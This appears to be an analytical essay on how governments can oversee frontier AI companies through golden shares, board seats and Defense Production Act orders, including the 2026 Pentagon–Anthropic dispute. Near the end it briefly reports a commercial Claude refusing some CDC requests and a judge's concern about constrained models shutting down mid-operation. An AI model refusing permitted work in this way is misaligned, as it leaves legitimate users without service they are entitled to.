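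A third judgment that day, *Commission v France* (C-483/99), better illustrates the problem of vagueness. France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine served a legitimate aim, the security of oil supplies, but the court struck it down because investors couldn't tell when the minister would refuse approval. Britain later argued that its golden share in the airport operator BAA was purely a matter of private company law. The court rejected that argument in 2003, so a government can't avoid the test by putting its veto in a company's charter.

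US Steel's charter would probably fail this test. It specifies what needs consent, down to the date and the percentage, but it sets no criteria for granting consent, no deadline for an answer and no duty to give reasons. American law doesn't require these terms, but they would make a veto easier for a company to tolerate. A government that had to state its reasons in court would also have more incentive to think them through.

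### Japan's share in Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company set up to make the most advanced chips, has received about 2.4 trillion yen in research and development support from its government. In February 2026 the government also invested 100 billion yen in shares, and it now holds a golden share, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026).

The design came from the economy ministry, METI. Its terms for the investment, the *指摘事項等*, list 13 decisions that the government may veto. Most concern the company's structure: dissolution, mergers, new shares and acquisitions. Two require Rapidus to get consent before it disposes of assets connected with its core technology, or signs, changes or transfers contracts with third parties about that technology, if the effect on the business could be significant. Another covers changes to the list of matters that the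 board must decide, so that Rapidus cannot avoid a veto by moving a sensitive decision away from the board.

The core-technology vetoes are probably the closest existing precedent for controlling model weights. A similar clause in an AI company's charter would cover selling the weights or licensing another company to run them. It might not cover launching a chatbot, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers see only the answers.

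Rapidus also shows how a government can combine a veto with voting rights that increase only in specified circumstances. In normal times the government limits its share of the votes to one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder's, which currently gives it 11.5%. METI's *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）*, the advice of an expert subcommittee, explains that the government limits its votes because managers need to decide quickly and heavy state control could put off customers and investors. The government's votes rise if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its main executives cannot work for a long period, or if it commits fraud, breaks the law, seriously breaches a contract or gives the government false reports. In each case the government must first consult the company and see no concrete prospect of improvement.

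This resembles the start-up contracts that Hart described. After the government invested another 150 billion yen in June 2026, its share of votes in an emergency rose to as much as 60%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). That is enough to elect directors but short of the two-thirds that the subcommittee wanted and that Japanese law requires for the biggest shareholder decisions. METI also monitors the company's technical progress, finances and sales with help from outside experts, so it is more likely to understand what it might veto. The trigger for false reports gives Rapidus a reason to give METI accurate information.

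### China's 1% shares

China uses small stakes in internet companies for a purpose closer to controlling AI outputs. Its rules on online news, in force since June 2017, provide for "special management shares" in qualifying news services. In practice, a state-backed investor buys about 1% of a company's main Chinese subsidiary and gets a board seat and special rights.

The social network Weibo disclosed one such deal to its American investors. In 2020 an affiliate of a state internet fund paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary. The affiliate could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain content decisions and future fundraising. In 2021 another state-backed investor got a 1% stake and one of three board seats at a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested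 that this stake matters only for the Chinese business.

The Weibo terms show that a government can write a veto over content into a company's governance. There is little evidence that such vetoes have changed particular decisions, because neither the companies nor the state publishes a record of their use. The share's effect is also hard to separate from that of the state's other powers, since China already had authority over ByteDance's content through licences and regulatory orders. In 2018, three years before the ByteDance investment, regulators ordered the company to shut down its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance complied, its founder apologised publicly, and the company promised to expand its content-review staff from 6,000 to 10,000.

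A director inside the company may still change how that authority works. Officials can hear of a new product earlier and object in a meeting instead of ordering a shutdown afterwards. Managers may also drop ideas that they expect the director to oppose, which would not show up in voting records. R Street fears similar influence in the United States, where a government with special rights over an AI company could push it to change what its models tell people.

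### "No release without consent"

If the government had bargained for a golden share in the company on the campus, the word "release" would be the weak point in the obvious clause: "The company shall not release a model without the government's consent."

The company could put the model to work on its own research, with thousands of copies running inside its systems, and say truthfully that it had released nothing. It could then give the model to ten trial customers, then to a thousand, and call each step a test. By the time it announced a release, the government would be deciding on something that had largely happened. A better clause might read:

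> The Company shall not release a Covered Model without the Agency's prior written consent. Covered Models include modified versions and models that an affiliate holds. "Release" means (a) using the model for anything except development or testing in a secured environment; (b) giving access to anyone outside the Company, except safety testers whom the Agency has approved; (c) transferring or publishing the weights; or (d) after an earlier consent, widening access or weakening a safeguard. The Agency shall decide within 30 days of receiving complete test results, and if it misses the deadline, the Company may proceed. The Agency may refuse consent or attach conditions only to prevent a hazard in the Schedule, and shall give reasons that a court can review. Each consent lasts six months, and the Company shall then end access unless it has a new consent.

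The exception for safety testers preserves the outside testing that the government needs, which a definition covering every outsider would block. The reference to affiliates addresses a gap in the US Steel golden share, which covers the American subsidiary but not Nippon's business elsewhere.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a poorly informed government is safest if nothing happens until it approves. The EU court preferred Belgium's arrangement, in which the company could act unless the minister objected in time. The deadline in this draft is a compromise between the two. The company may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but that period starts only when the agency has the complete test results, so it never starts for a company that hides a failed test.

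| Decision | Simple clause | Longer clause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Yes, if both sides agree on what counts as one | Yes, including internal use and trial access |
| Require or change safeguards | Only by bargaining before release | Yes, as a condition of consent or renewal |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | At the six-month renewal, but not for published weights |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | Only what the company offers to win consent | Test results before release; incident reports only if the agency makes them a condition |
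| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | No | No |

The expiry date gives the longer clause most of its extra reach. A government can't use a veto to order a company to switch off a model, but once permission expires, the company needs consent to keep the model on. Six months is a long time to wait if the model is already helping someone make a weapon, so a government that wants to withdraw models quickly still needs the power to order companies to switch them off.

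Declaring an unauthorised release void, as US Steel's sanction would, would not help much because it would not bring back published weights. The clause needs a penalty that deters a release, such as a large payment fixed in advance or extra votes for the government, as at Rapidus. Letting the agency seek an immediate court order when it learns of a coming release would also help. But the agency would need to know what the company is planning, and a veto alone does not place a government representative in the company's meetings.

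## Government-appointed directors and board observers

A government that wants to hear about a company's plans early can ask to appoint a director or a board observer. A *director* votes on board decisions, can see nearly all company records, and owes legal duties to the company. A *board observer* attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Observers generally owe the company only what they agreed to by contract, usually confidentiality.

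David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer on US Steel's board, is a recent example of a US government-appointed director. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) describes his task, and that of the president's designee, as monitoring the company's compliance. Shapiro does that work for the government, but under corporate law a director is supposed to work for the company.

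### Whom a director works for

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts require directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company and its stockholders ahead of everyone else, including whoever appointed them (the duty of loyalty).

The classic case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to study the purchase and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. They did not show the study to UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21. The court held that the two men owed UOP their full loyalty while they sat on its board, regardless of their duties to Signal.

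Similarly, a government nominee can argue for the government's view but can't vote a certain way just because an official told them to. How much this limit matters depends on the decision. If the government told its director on the AI campus to support giving a fifth of the chips to a federal laboratory for free, it is hard to see how that would be good for the company. Voting to hold back the model that failed its biological-risk test is much easier to defend, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Delaware courts rarely second-guess informed directors who act in good faith and have no personal stake.

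Directors at Anthropic and at OpenAI's operating company have even more discretion. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

In *Public Equity Stakes in U.S. Economic Policymaking*, Palladino argues that the government should vote its shares and sometimes take board seats because the public's interests differ from those of private shareholders. These interests do differ, but at an ordinary company a director who votes to advance the public's interests has to justify each vote as good for the company. Special arrangements can loosen this duty. For example, *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) describes a Pentagon agency that asks companies to waive the duty of loyalty.

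Federal ethics law creates a second problem. Without an exemption or waiver, it is a crime for federal officials to take part in a government matter that affects the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. An official on an AI company's board would therefore normally have to stay out of the government's decision about restricting that company's model, even though that official may be the best informed.

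### What a nominee can pass on

Directors can see almost any company information but generally may not share it. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the main rules in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a dispute over a director whose investment fund held shares in the company. If everyone understands that a director represents a particular stockholder, that stockholder can generally see the information too. But the board can sometimes withhold its lawyers' advice from a director, for example after it openly sets up a committee without that director, or once the director's interests clearly conflict with the company's.

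The second exception could often apply to a government that also regulates the company. Their interests are most likely to conflict when executives are asking their lawyers how to handle a failed safety test. A government that wants reports from its director would do better to secure a right to them in the charter or a statute than to rely on case law about investment funds.

Unlike directors, observers owe the company no duty of loyalty, so they can be wholly loyal to the government, but the company can ask them to leave meetings. A typical venture capital contract promises observers the same papers as directors, at the same time, but lets the company withhold material or close part of a meeting to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, or because of a conflict of interest. An unreleased model is itself a trade secret, so a company could use this clause to withhold most of what a government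 would want to know.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999, puts small sums into young technology companies on behalf of American intelligence agencies and often takes a board observer seat instead of a vote. An observer in a start-up's board meetings learns how many months of cash remain, which products are late and who might buy the company, which is useful to an agency that plans to depend on the product. To learn whether the technology works, In-Q-Tel relies more on a separate contract under which the company adapts and demonstrates it for government users. Because In-Q-Tel is not part of the government, an agency hears only what In-Q-Tel is free to relay.

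Microsoft had no representative on OpenAI's board in November 2023, and learned only minutes before the public that the directors were dismissing Sam Altman. It then obtained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer would presumably have given Microsoft earlier warning, if the directors had let one stay for that discussion.

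### Five directors at the Second Bank

The United States has appointed directors to the boards of private companies for two centuries, but never enough to win a vote on their own. The Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816, was a mostly private bank that held the government's money. The president appointed five of its 25 directors, with the Senate's consent.

President Andrew Jackson, a fierce opponent of the bank, gave the fullest account of the government directors' purpose. In a message to the Senate in March 1834, he called them public officers, placed on the board as "watchful sentinels". They would keep their seats even if the government sold every share. The five directors were meant to give the government a source of information other than the bank's own managers, so that the Treasury would know when to withdraw its deposits and the president would know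 when to start a court case to revoke the bank's charter.

Jackson's Treasury secretary, Roger Taney, complained that the bank had bypassed the government directors. Much of its important business went through an Exchange Committee, and the bank's president chose the committee's members. According to Taney, no government director had served on the committee since the start of 1833, and it made loans that most of the board didn't know about at the time.

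The Senate Committee on Finance investigated in 1834 and cleared the bank. The committee found that the board had created the Exchange Committee in 1817, with the government directors voting in favour. The original rule required members to rotate monthly, but the bank had let it lapse without any recorded decision to drop it. The book of domestic exchange dealings was open to every director on each day the board met to approve loans, so the senators saw no concealment.

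The Senate's majority opposed Jackson, which may have helped the bank, but the two accounts are mostly consistent. The Exchange Committee could lend first and show the board its books afterwards. A government director who disliked a loan could then press the board to demand more security, or repayment when the loan fell due. The senators thought this was enough. Later review might be enough for a loan, which the bank can call in, but not for the public release of a model's weights, which can't be undone.

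In April and August 1833, the government directors reported to Jackson that the bank had secretly spent large sums, which he took to be an attempt to influence elections. They had asked the board for an inquiry and an account of the money, but it refused, and they could do nothing more from inside the bank. That autumn, Jackson had the Treasury begin moving its money to other banks. He had already vetoed a new charter in 1832 and needed little persuading, but the reports gave him reasons he could publish.

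The Senate rejected four of the directors for another term because they had reported on the bank, and rejected them again when Jackson renominated them. He then declared that he would name nobody else, as The Spectator reported that June. Jackson complained that the Senate would reject any successor who reported on the bank, and that he would have to remove any who didn't.

Government appointment also did not guarantee that a director would be independent of the bank. Hammond (1947), in *Jackson vs Biddle*, notes that two of the three presidents of the Second Bank of the United States had been government directors, including Nicholas Biddle, who led the bank in its fight with President Jackson.

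### Union Pacific and Crédit Mobilier

Thirty years after Jackson's message, Congress gave public directors much better terms. The Union Pacific Railroad was building the eastern part of the first transcontinental line with federal land and bonds. Its 1862 charter provided for two government directors. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1864 raised this to five, alongside 15 elected by shareholders, and required at least one government director on every standing and special committee, which closed the gap Taney had complained about. The government directors were to inspect the line as often as necessary, answer the Interior secretary's questions, and pass on any information his department ought to have.

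The government-appointed directors did not prevent one of the largest corporate frauds of the century. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, a group of Union Pacific directors awarded construction contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a company they also controlled. The contracts overpaid Crédit Mobilier, enriching those directors at the railroad's expense. Trains magazine reports that a federal commission later put the insiders' cash profit from construction at $23.3 million, or nearly $1.17 billion in today's money.

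The scandal broke in 1872, when newspapers reported that politicians had received Crédit Mobilier shares. A House select committee's *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) examined whether Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading investor in the railroad, had used the shares to bribe fellow members. One recipient, James Brooks, was both a congressman and a government director of Union Pacific. The law barred government directors from owning stock in the railroad, but the profits went to Crédit Mobilier, and Brooks had taken shares in that company in his son-in-law's name. The House censured Ames and Brooks.

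Congress had also let the railroad's board decide what to pay the government directors for their time, which might help to explain why they later sided with the company in a dispute with the Treasury. Union Pacific owed the government 5% of its net earnings from the date the line was complete. The company claimed that this was October 1874, and the government directors endorsed that date in their 1875 report. The Treasury said it was November 1869, and the Supreme Court later agreed.

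After the scandal, Congress stopped relying on directors alone. An act of March 1873 let the Treasury inspect Union Pacific's books and correspondence at any time. The government also sued to recover the money, but a lower court dismissed the case and the Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 1879.

### COMSAT and Fannie Mae

The next experiment came out of a Senate deadlock over who should own America's communications satellites. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the result, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), as a compromise that created a new type of legal entity. Congress rejected government ownership but also refused to leave the system to the telephone companies alone. Title III of the 1962 statute made COMSAT a profit-seeking corporation rather than a government agency.

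Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. At first the telephone and telegraph companies elected six and the other shareholders elected six. Lee Loevinger, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time, recalled in an interview published by Comsat History that he had suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. He thought this probably did as much as any other factor to break the deadlock.

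The three seats existed to win votes in the Senate, and the Act didn't define the directors' role. Unlike the railroad directors of 1864, they had no special powers and no duty to report to anyone. Their role was unclear enough that the law professor Herman Schwartz wrote a *Harvard Law Review* article about it in 1965. The government controlled COMSAT mainly through the Federal Communications Commission, which the Act empowered to regulate the company's rates, purchasing and finances.

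Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned company with a federal charter to support the mortgage market, had the highest proportion of public directors of the four. The president appointed five of its 18 directors, or 28%. They had the same duties as the 13 elected by shareholders, but their one-year terms gave them little time to learn the accounts of one of the world's largest financial companies. In 2004, it was Fannie Mae's regulator that exposed serious accounting violations, and the company eventually cut its past earnings by $6.3 billion. President George W. Bush stopped filling the public seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008, weeks before the government took control of the company.

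Some critics thought the seats did harm, because investors could read a presidential appointment as a sign that the government would stand behind Fannie Mae's debts. An AI company with a government director on its board could get a similar benefit, because if it releases a dangerous model, the public may assume that the government approved the release.

### General Motors in 2009

The government was General Motors' lender when it removed the company's chief executive, but it had no director on the board and no voting shares. In December 2008 the Treasury had agreed to lend GM $13.4 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy, on condition that the company produce a credible recovery plan by the end of March.

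At the end of March the Obama administration rejected the plan and told Rick Wagoner, the chief executive, to step down. Stanford Law School's *The Directors Guild* reports that the White House signalled it would help replace most of the directors, and that the Treasury reportedly told GM to hire a search firm to find new ones. GM went bankrupt in June. The government received its 60.8% of the reorganised company only in July, in return for a rescue that *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) puts at $50 billion.

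GM would have run out of cash without the next instalment of government funding, so its board could not realistically refuse the government's demands. A government has less leverage over a frontier AI company that can quickly raise private money.

The government seems to have left the new board alone after choosing most of its members. In December 2009 the directors forced out Wagoner's successor, Fritz Henderson, and the administration said it had played no part. Choosing most of a board gives a government far more influence than instructing one member, and it avoids the loyalty problem because no director has to follow orders. But the government has to choose well. *The Directors Guild* questioned whether Treasury officials knew how to pick directors for banks and carmakers, and picking people who can judge a frontier model is presumably harder.

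### A seat at an AI company

If the government's contribution to the campus bought it one seat on a board of nine, its director might never review the failed model, because executives usually decide on releases. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, for example, left the main judgements about a model's dangers and safeguards to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who would inform the board. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, though the board now has a safety committee with a role in releases.

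A majority of the board could insist on making these decisions itself, but a single director can only propose it. Delaware law gives that director a reasonable argument. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for managers to report safety problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. Directors of an AI company who never ask for the results of biological-risk tests might face a similar claim, and a government nominee could point this out to the rest of the board.

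A stronger seat would come with four terms, which the charter or a statute should spell out:

1. *Committee membership.* The director sits on whichever body decides on releases, and that body must meet before each one. At the Second Bank, the decisions were made in a committee that the government directors weren't on.
2. *Test results.* The director gets complete results and incident reports when the executives do, including those from affiliates and contractors. Union Pacific's money left through a contractor.
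3. *Technical staff.* A few specialists read the results for the director. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they raise the chance that the government understands the choice instead of approving whatever the company proposes.
4. *A duty to report.* The director must tell a named agency about serious risks, and the company cannot treat this as a breach of confidence.

The Union Pacific directors had the first and fourth of these and still failed. The government should therefore pay the director and staff itself, and bar them from holding shares in the company, its suppliers or its rivals.

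| Decision | Observer | Ordinary director | Director with the four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | One vote, if the board decides at all | One vote, plus time to warn an agency |
| Require or change safeguards | No | Can propose them | Can propose them with evidence |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | Can propose it | Can propose it and warn an agency |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | Only what reaches the board, and the company may withhold it | Yes, on request, but may not be free to pass them on | Yes, and serious risks reach the agency |
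| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | No | One vote, which must serve the company | The same |

Even the strongest board seat secures only one of the five decisions, the one about information. A government could get much of the same information by requiring the company to file its test results, which costs less and doesn't make an official share responsibility for the company's choices. But a filing rule covers only what its drafters thought to ask for. A director can follow up on unexpected news, for example by asking why a test is late and learning that the team has quietly changed the pass mark.

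The effect of a director's warning depends on what the agency that receives it can do. Jackson could respond by moving the government's deposits. If the agency can delay a release, the warning may come in time to stop the failed model. Otherwise, the director can only vote against the release, lose eight to one, and have the dissent recorded in the minutes.

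## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the US government give orders to a company in which it has no shares and no board seat. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for products as varied as missiles and baby formula. The government routinely uses it to have its orders filled before those of a supplier's other customers, which at an AI company means priority access to computing power. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to go further and use the Act to get Anthropic's models without the limits that Anthropic had placed on their use.

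### Five powers in one statute

Three of the Act's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They give the government five powers that could matter to an AI company.

| Power | Title | What the government can do | On the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | I | Have its order filled before other orders | Pentagon jobs run before other customers' jobs |
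| Compelled acceptance | I | Make a capable company take an order | The company can't turn the Pentagon away |
| Allocation | I | Direct how materials, services or facilities are distributed | Officials reserve some chips or restrict their use |
| Purchases and loans | III | Pay companies to expand production | A loan pays for more electrical equipment |
| Information | VII | Require reports and records | The company reports its training runs and test results |

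Title III lets the federal government pay companies but doesn't let it give them orders. Title VII also contains the foreign takeover review through which the government obtained its golden share in US Steel.

The Act's powers of command are in Title I, which lets the government require companies to accept individual orders and give them priority. Title I also contains a much broader allocation power. The president may direct who gets materials, services and facilities, and may attach whatever "conditions" seem necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has barely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

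Title I excludes employment contracts from its priority rules. The government can therefore order a company to do a piece of work, but can't order the researchers to stay and do it.

### How a rated order works

Commerce Department regulations (15 CFR part 700) set out a routine procedure for using the priority power. A *rated order* looks like any other purchase order, except that it carries a priority rating, a delivery date and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations.

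The ordinary rating is DO. The higher rating, DX, is for programmes of the highest national priority. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order takes priority over both DO orders and unrated work. A new order can't displace an earlier one with the same rating.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Being busy with ordinary customers is no excuse. If the supplier can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may refuse an order in a few cases, including when:

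- the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it doesn't supply the item or perform the service
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

A supplier can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers when it needs their goods or services to fill the order.

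Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. The maximum prison sentence of one year is a better deterrent for executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

In return, the Act protects companies from liability for damage caused by obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out a judgment of about $24.5 million that Eastern Air Lines had won against McDonnell Douglas. The manufacturer had delivered jets late during the Vietnam War because military work came first. The Act protects companies only against claims by others and does not entitle them to reimbursement from the government. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, who had filled compulsory orders for it and wanted the government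 to reimburse them for their settlement with veterans.

### A third of the campus

Suppose the campus has 90,000 chips. The company uses 45,000 to serve customers' requests, 35,000 to train its next model, and 10,000 to fill a DO order from the Department of Energy. The Pentagon then places a DX order that needs 30,000 chips for 90 days.

The company should first ask exactly what the Pentagon has ordered. If the order is for raw computing power, and the company has only sold access to its models, it can argue that it doesn't perform that service. An order for enough model access to occupy 30,000 chips is much harder to refuse, because the company sells model access every day.

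Once the company accepts the order, it has to find 30,000 chips. It can leave the Energy Department's job running, because 80,000 chips are on unrated work. The order doesn't specify which unrated work to cut, so the company could slow its customers' service, delay its next model, or even take the chips from safety testing. A government that wanted to protect safety testing would have to negotiate that separately.

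The order is still a purchase, so the Pentagon would have to pay for the computing time. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, running 30,000 chips for 90 days (64.8 million chip-hours) would cost about $194 million. Customers whose service suffers couldn't sue the company for damage caused by complying with the order. The company would keep the model weights, and it could still use its other 60,000 chips to release the model that failed its biological-risk test.

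### The ultimatum to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in one of the two resulting lawsuits. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

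These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy. The Pentagon therefore already had real authority, in the sense used earlier, over how it used the model, but it lacked permission to go beyond the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", a term the Pentagon soon required in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

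The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same argument, saying that a company is free to decline the government's business but shouldn't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over their use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply.

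### The same model or a new one?

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the threat the next day, thinks its legality depends on whether the government would have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual limits or required Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model.

It is less clear whether the government could demand the existing model without its usage limits. The government would argue that removing the limits doesn't change the product, since the model's weights and abilities stay the same. It could rely on the allocation power, which has broad language about "conditions". Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of its service, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. The Act is unclear on whether the government can make a company supply a product it doesn't already offer. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the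 allocation power arguably favours the government, though neither side would win easily.

The priority power would have helped the Pentagon much less. The regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, and Anthropic had applied these two limits to the Pentagon from the start. Unless the Commerce Department stepped in, an ordinary rated order would probably have got the Pentagon faster service under the same limits.

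Retraining is a bigger demand, and Anthropic would have had a stronger case against it because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Act can require companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted that. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has also become wary of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes.

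The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, saying Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other laws, so the Pentagon would have started from a better position under the Defense Production Act. A retraining order would also raise free-speech objections that the courts have not settled.

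The government might win in court and still not get a good model. The researchers who know how to retrain Claude are like Hart's indispensable mine manager. They could resign, or comply so half-heartedly that the result was useless, and a judge would struggle to tell whether it failed because they did poor work or because the problem was hard.

### From command to exclusion

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

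The government had switched from a power to command a supplier to a power to exclude one. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the justifications for the two conflict. The Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act because it needed Claude, but the designation would mean that it couldn't safely keep using Claude.

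Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to guard against sabotage. Before the government used them against Anthropic, the only publicly disclosed use was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and that order covered only intelligence contracts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* describes two letters that Anthropic received on 4 March, each under a different law. One used section 3252 of title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

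| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims against the three measures |
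| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's only written rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had formally designated the company, the official who had written the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

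The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) but declined to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In his September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

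Lin found, on evidence the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which seems to conflict with this worry. But a model could still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon uses a different version and tests each model before deployment, which should catch many such refusals but perhaps not all.

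The two courts ruled on different laws, so both rulings can stand. Together they let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but don't let it stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. Lin's ruling also blocks the government-wide ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when the legislative record points to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full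 court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history updated in November, lists the case as ongoing and records no settlement.

### What the threat achieved

Baker argues that a power can be useful even if the government never invokes it, because a company that knows the government could compel it may agree to talk. Rozenshtein applies this argument to Hegseth, who he says didn't need to win in court as long as Anthropic found the threat credible.

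A threatened veto seems to have been enough at Granite City, but the threat against Anthropic failed. US Steel could comply at a modest cost and had already agreed to the veto. Anthropic would have had to give up limits it considered essential to its purpose, under a law whose application was in real doubt. It could also refuse and lose the customer, which it had already offered to accept.

The threat also did the government some harm, because Lin cited it as evidence that Hegseth did not really regard Anthropic as a danger. He had proposed days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security. A company can use such a threat as evidence against the government if the government later gives a different reason for acting.

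### Could the Act stop a release?

The Pentagon wanted to loosen safeguards. A government worried about the failed model on the campus would want to tighten them, and a priority order can't do that because it puts the government's work first without forbidding other work. A very large order might leave the company too few chips to serve a new model widely, but the regulations don't let the government order more than it needs, and the company could rent chips elsewhere or publish the weights.

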